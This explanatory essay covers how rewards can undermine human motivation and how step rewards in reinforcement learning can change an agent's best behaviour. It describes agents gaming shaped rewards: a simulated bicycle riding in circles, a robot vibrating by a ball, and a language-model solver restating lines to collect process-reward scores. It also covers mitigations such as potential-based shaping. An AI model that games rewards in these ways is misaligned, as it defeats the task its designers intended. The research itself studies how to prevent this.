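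Doctors may have lost some of their own motivation to give good care, as Ho and colleagues suggest, but the same drop could occur if they stopped doing work that no longer paid. To show that the payments left care worse than it would have been without them, researchers would need a comparison with practices that had never received them, and the English practices were still being paid.

Hirshleifer's trial in India comes closer to that comparison. Halfway through, seven classes switched from practice rewards to test rewards, while another seven had test rewards throughout. Hirshleifer found no sign that the earlier practice rewards did harm. Pupils who had received them in the first unit scored 0.35 standard deviations higher in the second than their current rewards would predict, although this carry-over was not reliably larger than the one from test rewards. But the second unit lasted only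 about six weeks, and pupils could not easily have stopped practising because the modules were still part of their normal classwork.

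## Why might a reward weaken the behaviour it pays for?

Scottish doctors recorded fewer foot checks after their payments ended. They may have come to care less about the checks, or they may have cared just as much but spent the time on something else. Psychologists and economists have proposed at least seven mechanisms that could cause such a drop, and several can operate at once. Some weaken a person's interest or sense of duty, while others leave the person's goals unchanged and work through the person's response to new payoffs. The mechanisms also have different requirements. For example, one that works through guesses about the payer's reasons can only affect an actor that makes such guesses.

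### Inferring one's motives from the reward

According to the theory of overjustification, people don't always know why they do things, so they work it out partly from their own behaviour and circumstances, much as they would for somebody else. If a girl draws without being offered a reward, the obvious explanation is that she likes drawing. If she draws to win a certificate, the certificate is enough to explain her behaviour, and she may conclude that she doesn't like drawing all that much. Once there are no more certificates to win, she has less reason to draw.

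Bénabou and Tirole (2003), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, describe an adult version that depends on poor memory. Writers halfway through a book may wonder why they are bothering. They can't quite recall how satisfying it was to finish the last one, but they remember choosing to write again for very little money, so they can infer that the satisfaction must have been considerable, and carry on. Writers with a large advance can't infer this, because the money would explain their choice.

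Lepper's nursery experiment comes close to isolating this mechanism, because only the children who expected a certificate lost interest. But the experiment doesn't rule out that they lost interest because the promise made them feel controlled.

Attribution theories, which include overjustification, also predict that a reward does more harm when it is prominent in people's minds. Hendijani and Steel (2022), in *Reward Salience and Choice in a Controlling Context*, tested this with 195 business students, who memorised seven lists of 12 words. Some earned 25 cents for each word they recalled, and the payment was made prominent for only some of these students. Prominent payment improved recall and self-reported motivation compared with inconspicuous payment or none. The researchers had deliberately chosen a demanding task with time pressure, and they argue that a prominent reward suits a setting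 where people already feel controlled. However, they measured all kinds of motivation together, before the students collected their money, so the students might have lost interest in the task itself without the results showing it.

Overjustification doesn't fully explain how people rate their own interest in a task. If a reward convinces people that they don't much like the task, they should report less interest in it. Yet in the 1999 meta-analysis by Deci and colleagues, expected rewards lowered reported interest far less than they lowered the time people spent on the task when free to choose. Missing data explain only part of the difference.

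Overjustification can occur only if an actor is unsure of its own motives and infers them from what it did and what it stood to gain. Those inferences must then influence what it does next.

### Feeling controlled or competent

Under cognitive evaluation theory, a reward can weaken someone's interest in puzzles even if they know they love them, because they may dislike being managed. Albrecht, Abeler and colleagues (2014), in *The brain correlates of the effects of monetary and verbal rewards*, explain that the theory bases intrinsic motivation on the needs for self-determination and competence. Paying people for each puzzle they solve can affect both needs. It pressures them to work for the money, which lowers their interest, and confirms that they are good at puzzles, which raises it. The overall effect depends on which feeling is stronger, so the same reward can help or harm depending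 on how the payer presents it.

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that vary only the wording of praise. In the few such studies that Deci and colleagues pooled, plain praise raised interest and pressuring praise lowered it. Both groups learned that they had done well, so a difference in perceived competence is unlikely to explain the result.

The theory is harder to test when nobody measures how controlled people feel. A researcher can call a reward controlling if interest falls and informative if it rises, so no result would count against the theory. For example, when the pupils who chose their own maths games lost the most interest, a defender could say that writing down the choice had felt like a commitment. Researchers therefore need to measure the feeling of control separately from interest, as some of the employee surveys in Lehtivuori's thesis did.

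This mechanism works only if the actor cares about choosing its own actions and being good at what it does, and can experience a reward as pressure. If an actor responded only to the size of a reward, the wording that came with the reward would make no difference.

### What a worker can learn from an offer

A child who is offered money to read a book may infer that the parent knows the book is dull. Bénabou and Tirole built their main model around this inference, and its basic version does not include resentment or a dislike of control.

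In the model, the payer knows the task's burden on the worker, c, which includes boredom and effort. The worker has only a private clue about c, σ, such as a friend's opinion or a first impression. A higher σ is evidence of a more pleasant task. A worker who tries succeeds with probability θ. Success is worth V to the worker and W to the payer, who can promise a bonus b for it.

A worker who knew the cost would try whenever θ(V + b) ≥ c. Without that knowledge, the worker has to use an estimate, and tries if

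θ(V + b) ≥ E[c | σ, b]

The right-hand side is the cost the worker expects, given the clue and the size of the bonus. The bonus appears on the left as a payment and on the right as evidence about that cost.

A payer has more reason to offer a large bonus when a task is unpleasant, because the worker has probably picked up a discouraging clue and may need some persuasion. If the task is pleasant, the worker will probably try anyway, and the payer can save the money. Workers who understand this will take a larger bonus as evidence of a worse task. Bénabou and Tirole call this the trust effect, because a small bonus shows that the payer trusts the worker to be motivated.

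In a simplified example with invented numbers, a child is certain to succeed at a task (θ = 1), and success is worth 7 to the child. The effort subtracts 4 from that value if the task is pleasant and 8 if it is tedious, and the child thinks the two are equally likely. The child knows that the parent offers a bonus of 3 only for tedious tasks.

| Situation | Cost the child expects | Expected gain from trying |
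|---|---|---|
| The child doesn't know yet whether there will be a bonus | 6 | 7 − 6 = 1 |
| The parent offers a bonus | 8 | 7 + 3 − 8 = 2 |
| The parent later stops the bonus | 8 | 7 − 8 = −1 |
| The parent never offers a bonus | 4 | 7 − 4 = 3 |

The bonus raises the expected gain by 1 instead of 3, because it also makes the child expect the task to be more tedious. After the bonus stops, the child still thinks the task is tedious and gives up. In a fuller version of the model, the payer sometimes withholds a bonus from a less able worker because offering it would reveal the bad news, so the absence of a bonus is a less reliable sign of good news.

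The model can explain a smaller rise than expected during payment and a loss after withdrawal, but in this basic form it doesn't explain a fall during payment. In the model, a larger bonus for any given task always makes the worker more likely to try, because otherwise the payer would save money by offering the smaller one. The model therefore doesn't fit the results for pupils who raised less for charity when they could keep 1% of what they raised, unless we assume that whoever set the rate made a mistake.

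Bénabou and Tirole also warn that simple comparisons can make bonuses look worse than they are. Payers offer the largest rewards to people who would otherwise be the least likely to work. An observer who found that well-rewarded people did less might blame the rewards, although those people would have done even less without them.

The offer of a reward is bad news only if the person offering it knows something the worker doesn't and is more inclined to offer a reward when the news is bad. Bénabou and Tirole think this may be why the hidden costs of rewards are less controversial in schools than at work. Children know little about their own abilities, while many jobs have standard terms and familiar duties.

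The effect reverses if payers are more inclined to offer rewards when they have good news. Suppose only talented people learn much from practising a skill. A teacher who offers a reward for practice then shows confidence in the pupil, since the reward would be wasted on someone who would learn little. A surprise bonus can also show workers that their performance was better or more valuable than they realised.

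The typing experiment by Kvaløy and colleagues, in which a piece rate raised output only alongside encouragement, offers some support for signalling. They suggest that the kind words gave the students another way to interpret the money, while the money made the words more believable. But the words could also have made the pay feel less controlling. The researchers' model allowed for either result, so the experiment did not test a firm prediction. A cleaner test would be to tell some workers that a coin toss had decided their bonus. A random bonus gives no information about the task, so any effect of signalling should disappear.

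One objection is that workers can find out for themselves what a task is like. Deci's students had already spent a session on the puzzles before he offered them money, so they had little reason to rely on his opinion of how enjoyable the puzzles were. Bénabou and Tirole reply that a discouraged worker may never try a task, and that trying it does not always reveal its value. This reply is more convincing for schoolwork, where the benefits may arrive years later, than for a puzzle people have just played with.

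Signalling requires an actor that sees whoever offers the reward as having their own knowledge and reasons. The actor must also be uncertain about the task or its own ability, or it would have nothing to learn from the offer.

### When a duty becomes a purchase

A payment can also change what people think they owe one another. When a day-care centre has no fine for lateness, a late parent may feel guilty about keeping the teacher waiting. If there is a fine, the parent may feel that paying it entitles them to the extra time. This can happen even if the parent learns nothing from the fine about the cost of lateness or their own character, because the fine changes how people understand the arrangement.

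Bénabou and Tirole cite a 1997 survey by Frey and Oberholzer-Gee in parts of Switzerland where the government was considering a nuclear waste store. When the survey added an offer of public compensation, the share of people willing to have the store in their community fell by half. Money should have made the store more attractive to anyone weighing costs and benefits. Residents may have seen accepting the store as a civic duty until the offer made it seem like a commercial transaction. The offer may also have had a signalling effect, leading them to think the store was dangerous. However, the offer was only a survey question, so people lost no money by refusing it.

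The continued lateness in Haifa after the fine ended is also ambiguous, since parents may have learned that nothing worse would happen to them. In both cases researchers inferred a change in norms mainly from what people did or agreed to do. Stronger evidence would come from asking people, before and after a payment, what they thought they owed and what others expected of them. Metcalf and colleagues did not find the expected shift in moral concerns in their survey, but they asked only about an imagined day-care centre.

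Kvaløy and colleagues mention the economist Dirk Sliwka's related idea that a pay scheme may signal a social norm that workers prefer to follow. For instance, a worker who sees a strict bonus scheme might conclude that colleagues won't work hard without one, and stop making an effort that nobody else seems to make.

An actor can respond in these ways only if it recognises social norms or obligations. For a reward to turn a duty into a purchase, the actor must also treat buying a service differently from owing someone a favour.

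### Effort moves to the paid work

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of workers who have several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure well. A school, for example, can measure pupils' exam results much more easily than their curiosity. If the school pays a teacher only for exam results, the teacher may spend less time on everything else.

Suppose that a worker has ten hours to divide between measured work m and unmeasured work u, and gets a benefit of

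2√m + 2√u

Because of the square roots, each extra hour on a task brings less benefit than the one before. An extra hour is worth about 1/√m on measured work and 1/√u on unmeasured work. The worker does best when these two values are equal, so they spend five hours on each.

A reward now doubles the benefit of measured work, so the total becomes 4√m + 2√u. An extra hour of measured work is worth 2/√m, and the worker does best when

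2/√m = 1/√u

So m is four times u, and the worker spends eight hours on measured work and two on unmeasured work. Unmeasured work has fallen by 60% even though no motive has weakened, since the term for the benefit of unmeasured work, 2√u, is unchanged.

The employer may still lose out, because if the original formula also describes what the two kinds of work are worth to the employer, their total value falls from 8.94 to 8.49, before counting the cost of the reward. Doubling the benefit of both kinds of work would restore the even split, but the employer can't do that without a way to measure u. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, employers therefore have a reason to keep rewards for measured work weak, even when that work is valuable.

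The fall in unmeasured work, u, depends on the total being fixed at 10 hours. Suppose the worker could choose any number of hours, each equally burdensome, and the burden was just high enough that without the reward they would do 5 hours of each kind. Doubling the benefit of measured work would then raise measured work from 5 hours to 20 and leave unmeasured work at 5.

The Houston maths trial is a good real-world example, because the weakest pupils fell behind in unpaid subjects while average enjoyment ratings did not change. Bénabou and Tirole describe a similar argument by the psychologists John Condry and James Chambers. People paid to solve problems typically choose easier ones than people who expect no payment, so they may earn more now but learn less that would help them later.

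Divided effort does not explain everything that happens after a reward stops. The worker in the example would immediately return to five hours of each kind, so a lasting loss needs a further cause, such as missed practice. Bénabou and Tirole also point to programmes that reward people for losing weight, giving up smoking or wearing seat belts. Alfie Kohn's 1993 survey of such programmes found that rewarded people complied better at the start but worse in the long run than people without rewards. Competition for time is unlikely to explain this result for seat belts, because wearing one takes hardly any time from other activities. Divided effort also does not explain why some rewarded people say they find a task less interesting.

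This mechanism requires less of an actor than the others so far. The actor needs only a limited resource, such as time or attention, and a tendency to use more of it where the reward is higher.

### Narrowed search and choking

People can also do worse under a reward while trying as hard as they can, sometimes because they stop looking for better methods. Schwartz's students settled on one winning sequence of button presses and later struggled to work out the rule. Condry and Chambers suggested that rewards often draw attention away from the activity and towards getting the reward.

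Narrowed search is hard to separate from divided effort. Schwartz's students had good reason not to explore while each success earned a reward, so their trouble finding the rule afterwards is stronger evidence of narrowed search. An actor's search can narrow in this way if it becomes more likely to repeat whatever has earned a reward while better options are still undiscovered, even if it has no feelings about the reward.

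In 2009, Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues published a well-known set of experiments on choking, the loss of skill under pressure. In rural India, people played games that tested memory, creativity and motor skill. Those who could win the largest prizes, worth several months of ordinary spending, did worse than those playing for small or medium ones. The researchers also offered American students small or large prizes for two tasks. With the larger prize, the students did better at pressing keys quickly but worse at a task that involved adding numbers.

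The key-pressing task shows that the larger prize did motivate the students. If they had lost interest, they should have pressed the keys more slowly too. A common explanation for their worse performance on the other task is that high stakes make people too agitated to think clearly, which matters little for pressing keys.

Choking requires an actor whose abilities get worse under pressure, through something like nerves or excessive attention to its own movements. It can't account for most of the crowding out in field studies, because the harmful payments were usually small and a task like collecting a child on time takes little concentration. Choking should also end when the stakes are removed, unless a bad experience makes people anxious about trying again.

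### Disappointment when a reward stops

Someone used to being paid may compare unpaid work with the earlier paid work. Suppose a student gets 5 points of enjoyment from a puzzle and a payment worth another 3. After a while, the student expects 8. When the payment stops, the student still gets 5 from the puzzle, but that is 3 less than expected. A student who was never paid expects 5 and gets 5. Bardach and Murayama, in *The role of rewards in motivation*, mention this contrast effect as an alternative to the idea that rewards reduce people's sense of control.

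People can feel a contrast when payment ends even if they knew it would. They are more disappointed if they expected it to continue, and they may also resent the person who stopped it. The cookie-tasting experiment supports this only weakly. Volunteers who lost their pay without warning seemed to rate the cookies less carefully, while pay did no later harm to those who knew it would stop.

If people get used to not being paid, as they got used to being paid, their motivation should recover. Deci and colleagues found that the undermining effect in children was no weaker after more than a week, which counts against a quick recovery. But they compared different experiments, and a child who returns to the same drawing materials may remember the lost prize, so the contrast between being rewarded and not being rewarded could still play some part.

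To show a contrast effect, an actor needs only an expectation that rises with past rewards and adjusts slowly when they stop, and a tendency to respond to the gap between what it expected and what it got. Contrast can't explain behaviour that declines while the reward is still arriving as promised.

### What brain imaging can decide

If a reward reduces people's interest, their brains might respond less to success at the task afterwards. Murayama, Matsumoto and colleagues (2010) looked for this in *Neural basis of the undermining effect of monetary reward on intrinsic motivation*, using functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Participants played a game in which they tried to stop a stopwatch at five seconds. One group earned money for good performance in the first of two sessions, and the other never did. The paid group later played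 less often when free to do as they liked.

Murayama and colleagues compared the brain's responses to news of success and news of failure. In the anterior striatum and the midbrain, which are part of the brain's reward system, the difference was larger in the paid group than in the unpaid group while money was available, and smaller after the payments stopped. Part of the prefrontal cortex showed the same pattern when participants learned that the game was coming next. They concluded that the brain combines the value of the money and the value of the task in one valuation system.

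Two later studies did not find the same drop. Albrecht and colleagues gave 64 people pairs of pictures and asked them to count the differences. The first and third rounds had no rewards. In the second, some people earned €1 for each correct answer, some received praise, and the rest were only told whether they were right. For the doctoral thesis *Beyond the Undermining Effect*, Ayabe used the stopwatch game again with 54 people. Some received 200 yen (about $1.40) for each success, some heard applause, and the rest got neither. Ayabe measured how much more the brain's reward system responded to the game than to a stopwatch that stopped by itself.

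| Study | Brain response after the reward stopped | What people did afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Murayama and colleagues | Lower in the paid group than in the unpaid group | The paid group chose to play less |
| Albrecht and colleagues | No drop after money, and a rise after praise | No reliable differences between groups in puzzles solved |
| Ayabe | Fell in the group with no reward, but held up after money and applause | The paid group chose to play less, and the applause group did not |

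The result from Albrecht and colleagues is less of a contradiction than it appears. The paid participants did not perform reliably worse than the others after the money stopped, and they rated the puzzles just as fun. If the money had not undermined their interest, there was no reason to expect a weaker brain response. The study also had no free-choice period, so it could not show whether they would have chosen to stop doing the puzzles.

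Ayabe's results are more puzzling, because the paid group played less even though their brains responded to the game as strongly as before. Ayabe explains this by separating liking, the pleasure of playing, from wanting, the urge to start. Losing the money would then have reduced wanting but not liking. However, the participants' own ratings of liking declined in the two rewarded groups but not in the unrewarded one. Ayabe trusts the brain measure more because participants gave their ratings from memory at the end, but that assumes the brain response measures liking. The study also has no brain scans from before the rewards began, so the money and applause may have changed the baseline from which Ayabe measured the decline.

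If Murayama's result replicates, it will be evidence against divided effort as a full explanation of the undermining effect. Participants in the scanner could not choose how to divide their time, and divided effort does not explain why success would matter less once the payment is over. But overjustification, feeling controlled, signalling and disappointment could each make success at an unpaid game less rewarding. Disappointment is especially plausible because parts of the reward system respond to the difference between expected and actual reward.

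To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change the conditions each one depends on. For instance, they could warn some participants that the money will stop, or tell others that chance decided who was paid. Brain scans could then add to the behavioural evidence, but comparing scans of paid and unpaid people can't identify the cause by itself.

### Are intrinsic and extrinsic rewards really separate?

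Bardach and Murayama argue against distinguishing sharply between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation, although several of these explanations treat them as different things, one of which can displace the other. They define a reward as anything that strengthens behaviour, including the pleasure of learning something as well as money or food. Both kinds of reward activate the brain's reward network, particularly the ventral striatum, and Bardach and Murayama think that both work at least partly through the same learning process.

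Interest in an activity and desire for a reward are also hard to separate in ordinary life. A student may enjoy programming and also want a well-paid job in it. A grade can be a prize, or it can show students how much they have learned, which is satisfying in itself. *Neurocognitive effects of interest on reward valuation and effort investment* supports a similar view and suggests distinguishing incentives valued as a means to an end from interest in an activity for its own sake.

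On this account, an outside reward can help create interest. A bored pupil may start reading about the Romans to win a prize. Once the pupil knows a little, new questions come up, the subject's importance becomes clearer and the next book is easier to follow. Learning then becomes rewarding enough to continue without the prize. Bardach and Murayama warn that outside rewards may interrupt this process once it has begun. The same prize could therefore increase a beginner's interest and reduce an enthusiast's, which fits Calder and Staw's finding that pay made blank jigsaws more enjoyable and picture jigsaws less so. Bardach and Murayama call for more research on how one kind of motivation turns into the other.

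The two kinds of reward activate the same brain region, but they are not interchangeable. Bardach and Murayama accept that interest can sustain itself in a way that payment does not. A pupil who works for a prize needs someone to keep providing it, while one who has become curious about the Romans can keep finding new questions after the prizes stop.

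## When does a step reward change which behaviour is best for an agent?

In reinforcement learning, the best policy is the one with the highest expected return, so a step reward that changes the returns can also change which policy is best. An agent can then abandon the behaviour its designers wanted without losing interest in the task or forming any opinion of whoever rewards it. This usually happens because the agent can collect more reward from the steps than from finishing the task. Designers can keep the best policy from changing by giving the step reward a particular mathematical form, but a score for how good each step looks doesn't normally have that form.

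### The bicycle that went in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. The agent had to learn to balance and steer at the same time. An agent that keeps falling over will almost never reach a distant goal by chance, so it would have learned very little at first from a reward for arriving. In their first experiments, they therefore rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal.

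The agent learned to ride in circles. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on a 1999 paper with the same title, Klassen (2016) quotes their explanation that they had not punished the agent for driving away from the goal. On each lap it earned rewards while heading towards the goal and lost nothing while heading away. The circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, went around the starting point, although some later papers place them around the goal.

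*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) mentions a similar case. Designers rewarded a football-playing robot for touching the ball, and it learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate.

### When circling beats finishing

Suppose an agent starts at A and can move to B. From B it can go on to the goal, which ends the attempt, or back to A. Reaching the goal pays 4. Because B is on the way, the designer adds a step reward of 1 for entering it. The discount factor γ is 0.9, so a reward loses a tenth of its value for every move the agent has to wait. An agent that goes straight to the goal gets

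1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6

An agent that moves back and forth between A and B forever collects 1 on every second move:

1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26

Circling is therefore the best policy. Without the step reward, finishing would return 3.6 and circling would return 0. The designer could make finishing best again by raising the goal reward above about 4.74 or by cutting the step reward below about 0.84.

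These thresholds depend heavily on the discount. With a step reward of 1, the goal reward must exceed γ/(1 − γ²), which is about 50 when γ is 0.99. When γ is 1, as in nearly all training of language models, no goal reward is large enough to make reaching the goal better than circling forever.

Real attempts usually have a length limit. With γ at 1 and a limit of 20 moves, the agent does best by circling until the last move, then entering the goal. This earns ten step rewards and the goal reward, a total of 14, compared with 5 for going straight to the goal. A designer who checked only whether the agent reached the goal would miss that it took ten times as many moves as it needed.

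### Step rewards that cancel out

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a general solution, potential-based shaping, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which can stand for how promising the state is. For a move from state s to state s′, the agent then receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

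The agent receives a reward for a big enough increase in potential and a penalty for going back. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding F leaves the best policies unchanged, whatever potentials the designer chooses.

To see why, add up the discounted extra rewards over an attempt of N moves, from state s₀ to state s_N:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᴺ⁻¹[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_{N−1})] = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

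Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. If the potential is zero where the attempt ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. If the attempt never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials stay within some limit, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks towards zero, which leaves the same result. The agent can't affect −Φ(s₀), because it doesn't choose where it starts. Subtracting the same amount from every policy's return cannot change their order, and Klassen adds that nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal for the same reason.

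In the example, let Φ(B) be 1 and the other potentials 0.

| Move | Extra reward | Extra reward plus goal reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B to A | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | −1 |
| B to the goal | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | 3 |

Finishing now returns 0.9 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.6. A lap returns 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0, so circling forever also returns 0. The agent would get the same returns with no step reward, but it now gets a reward as soon as it reaches B.

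The discount factor inside F matters too. If the designer gave a reward of 1 for entering B and a penalty of 1 for leaving it, the agent would still gain 0.1 on each lap, because the penalty comes one move later than the reward and so is discounted more. Circling forever would then return about 0.53. Finishing is still better when the goal's reward is 4, but circling would be better if that reward were less than about 0.47.

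A good potential can speed up learning considerably. In one task in the 1999 paper, an agent on a grid had to pick up numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential rose with the number of flags collected, so the agent received a reward for each flag before it finished the task. Ng, Harada and Russell suggested choosing a potential close to each state's value, which is the return an agent could expect from that state if it acted as well as possible.

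### Conditions and limits

The potential has to be zero wherever an attempt ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows what can happen otherwise, using an agent that chooses between two final states, one worth 0 and the other worth 100. The designer has mistakenly given the worthless state a potential of 1,000 and the valuable one a potential of 10. With γ at 0.9, entering the worthless state gives a reward of 900 and entering the valuable one gives 109, so the agent chooses the worthless state. If both final potentials are set to zero, the rewards are 0 and 100 again.

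Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the condition also covers attempts that stop at a time limit. An agent that has built up a high potential must lose all of it when the attempt ends, whether or not it has succeeded. When γ is 1, the proof also requires every attempt to end eventually.

Some training methods compare the total rewards of several attempts at the same problem. With no discounting, a potential-based step reward changes every total by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the advantages stay the same and the step reward has no effect on training. It can help only if the method evaluates each step separately. The shaped return from any step onwards is the original return minus the potential of the current state, so the potential acts as a baseline for that step.

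Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a partial converse, that without knowing more about the task, a designer can't guarantee that any other kind of added reward will preserve the best policy. According to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping*, their proof relied on an assumption about how actions lead from one state to another, which later work relaxed. Other step rewards can still be harmless in a particular task. If the reward for reaching the goal in the example were 5, a plain bonus of 1 for entering B would not be potential-based, but finishing would still be best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result by identifying all the reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

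The theorem also doesn't determine how quickly an agent learns, or whether training finds the best policy in the time available. Many agents learn by keeping and updating an estimate of the return from each action. Müller and Kudenko tested such agents on a 25-by-25 grid, using the ideal potential. An agent whose estimates all started at 0 quickly learned a good route, but agents whose estimates started at 1 or −1 had not settled on one after 100,000 training steps.

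The starting estimates matter because they have much the same effect as the potential. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for several learning methods, an agent with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as an agent without those rewards that starts with the potentials added to its estimates. In these cases the step reward works more like a hint at the start of training than an ongoing incentive.

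Discounting can also make the hint misleading. If γ is 0.9 and the agent moves from a state with potential 9 to one with potential 9.5, it receives 0.9 × 9.5 − 9 = −0.45, a penalty for making progress. The penalty doesn't change which policy is best, but an agent early in training may learn to avoid a useful move.

### Scoring how good a step looks

A process reward model usually gives a high score to a line of working that looks sound, and the solver keeps that score whatever happens next. If the solver restates the line in different words, it may earn the score again. A potential-based reward would reward the restatement only if it improved the solver's position.

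Loops work a little differently in text, because everything a solver writes makes the text longer, so it never returns to exactly the same state. With no discounting, any set of step scores can therefore be treated as potential-based, where the potential is the running total of scores and each new score is the change in potential from one line to the next. The scores break the rule only at the end, where the potential should return to zero but the solver keeps the total. In the earlier table of four attempts at a maths problem, attempt C got 1.2 for six plausible lines and a wrong answer. It would have got 0 if the engineers had deducted the running total at the end.

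Another option is to reward each step for how much it changes the solver's chance of eventually getting the right answer. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) recommends this over rewarding how promising the solution is after each step. The table uses invented numbers for the solver's chance.

| Line of working | Chance before | Chance after | Reward for the level | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
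| A useful substitution | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | +0.3 |
| The same result in other words | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| A slip in the algebra | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.5 |

A reward for the level of the solver's chance of reaching a right answer gives as much for the repetition as for the substitution, and gives a little even for the mistake. Rewards for progress, meaning changes in that chance, telescope, so their sum is the final chance minus the starting chance. If the solver starts with a chance of 0.3, they add up to 0.7 for every solution that ends in a right answer and −0.3 for every one that ends in a wrong answer, however many lines it contains.

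*Rewarding Progress* recommends estimating the chances of success with a separate policy, called a prover, rather than the policy being trained. A weak policy would fail from almost any position, so its own chances would hardly change from line to line. In a simplified task where the researchers knew the true progress, a policy that started out mediocre reached 100% accuracy after 350 rounds of training on final results and progress together. A policy trained on final results alone did not learn to produce even partly correct answers.

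Outside such a task, a model has to estimate progress and will make mistakes. If the reward is always the difference between successive outputs of one fixed scorer, mistakes in the middle of the solution cancel when the rewards are added up. If a model estimates each step's progress separately, the mistakes can accumulate, and a solver may find kinds of steps that the model consistently overrates.

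Müller and Kudenko (2026) use this cancelling in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*. They showed pairs of pictures from simulated robot tasks, such as opening a drawer, to a small model that handles images and text, and asked it which picture was closer to the goal. They then trained a scorer on its answers. An earlier system had used a scorer of this kind directly as the reward, so errors could lead the robot to the wrong behaviour. Müller and Kudenko used theirs as a potential, so errors could slow learning but could not change which behaviour was best. This let them use a smaller, less accurate model. They also kept the potential below 0.9 when reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, because otherwise the final deduction could cancel the immediate reward for finishing.

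### Bonuses that depend on the past

Potentials that depend only on the current state can't represent a novelty bonus, which shrinks each time an agent returns to the same place. These bonuses can strongly distract an agent. In one experiment, researchers put a screen showing random images in a simulated maze. An agent with a bonus for seeing things it could not predict tended to stay and watch the screen.

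Several researchers have tried to extend the 1999 guarantee to bonuses like these. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that it still holds if the potential changes over time. In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method for converting a much wider range of rewards into potential-based ones, but Behboudian and colleagues found in 2022 that the method protected only the first action in an attempt. Behboudian's group proposed reducing the weight on the bonus to zero before training ends, so that the agent finishes training on the original reward alone. The agent still needs enough time at that stage to unlearn any bad behaviour it picked up from the bonus.

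Forbes and colleagues (2024) let the agent collect bonuses throughout training but later subtract them from its reward. In the simplest version, with no discounting, an agent that had earned novelty bonuses of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 would lose 0.6 on its last move. Other versions subtract each bonus after a fixed delay. In two small grid tasks, the method stopped agents from settling on the wrong behaviour and sometimes sped up training. The guarantee that bonuses won't change which behaviour is best doesn't cover a bonus whose size depends on what the agent does later.

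Repayment worked less well in a harder task. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested it in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game whose rewards are so rare that agents need some kind of exploration bonus to find them consistently. Neither the repayment methods nor the fading method did better than an ordinary novelty bonus with no guarantee.

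Their new method changes a bonus only where it would affect which action is best. Suppose that, before any bonuses, the best action in some state has a return of 10 and another has a return of 8. A bonus of 1 for the weaker action is harmless, because 9 is still less than 10. A bonus of 3 would make it the better choice, so the method cuts the bonus to just under 2. The best policies therefore stay the same, even though the total bonus can depend on what the agent does, which potential-based shaping doesn't allow. Agents trained this way did better in *Montezuma's Revenge* than agents with the ordinary bonus. The exact guarantee requires the true returns, but in practice the method has to use the agent's estimates of them.

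*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of methods that adjust rewards during training. Researchers do not yet know how fast a reward can change before it makes learning unstable.

### When a means becomes an end

An agent can get a step reward that nobody decided to add. Engineers often train a reward model on people's preferences between pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour. A person may prefer a clip of an agent climbing a ladder because there is a key at the top. The standard method assumes that people judge only the rewards within the clip, so the reward model may learn that climbing ladders is good in itself.

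In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) describe this as confusing a state's reward with its value, and prove that even slight confusion can be disastrous. Their example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, which gives no reward and is hard to leave. From there it reaches an intermediate state, where it receives a reward of −1 per step. It can stay there or go on to the goal, which gives a large reward and sends it back to the common state.

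If reaching the goal gives a reward of 20 and the agent needs an average of 100 steps to leave the common state, a full round takes an average of 102 steps and gives a total reward of 19. Now suppose the reward model mistakenly gives the intermediate state +1 instead of −1.

| Behaviour | True reward per step | Learned reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keep going round to the goal | 0.19 | 0.21 |
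| Stay in the intermediate state | −1 | 1 |

An agent that maximises the learned reward stays in the intermediate state forever and receives the worst possible true reward. The error in the learned reward is small compared with the goal reward of 20, but the agent can benefit from it at every step, whereas it can reach the goal only about once in a hundred steps.

To measure the confusion, Marklund and colleagues treat the learned reward as a mixture:

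learned reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

Scaling the result or adding a constant makes no difference. The paper proves that for any fixed β above zero, however small, the worst policy in its example becomes the best one if the goal reward is large enough and the common state is hard enough to leave. It also shows that the standard method can produce complete confusion. With unlimited data, the method learns only the value if people compare single moves from the same state and take future rewards into account.

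Value is also the potential that Ng, Harada and Russell recommended. Giving an agent changes in value as an extra reward leaves its best policy unchanged, but an agent that receives the value itself as its reward may stop halfway and stay there. Marklund and colleagues cite a related result by Knox and colleagues on rewarding each action by its advantage over the best available action. Using the exact advantage preserves the best policies, but agents trained on learned approximations of it did badly in a set of test tasks.

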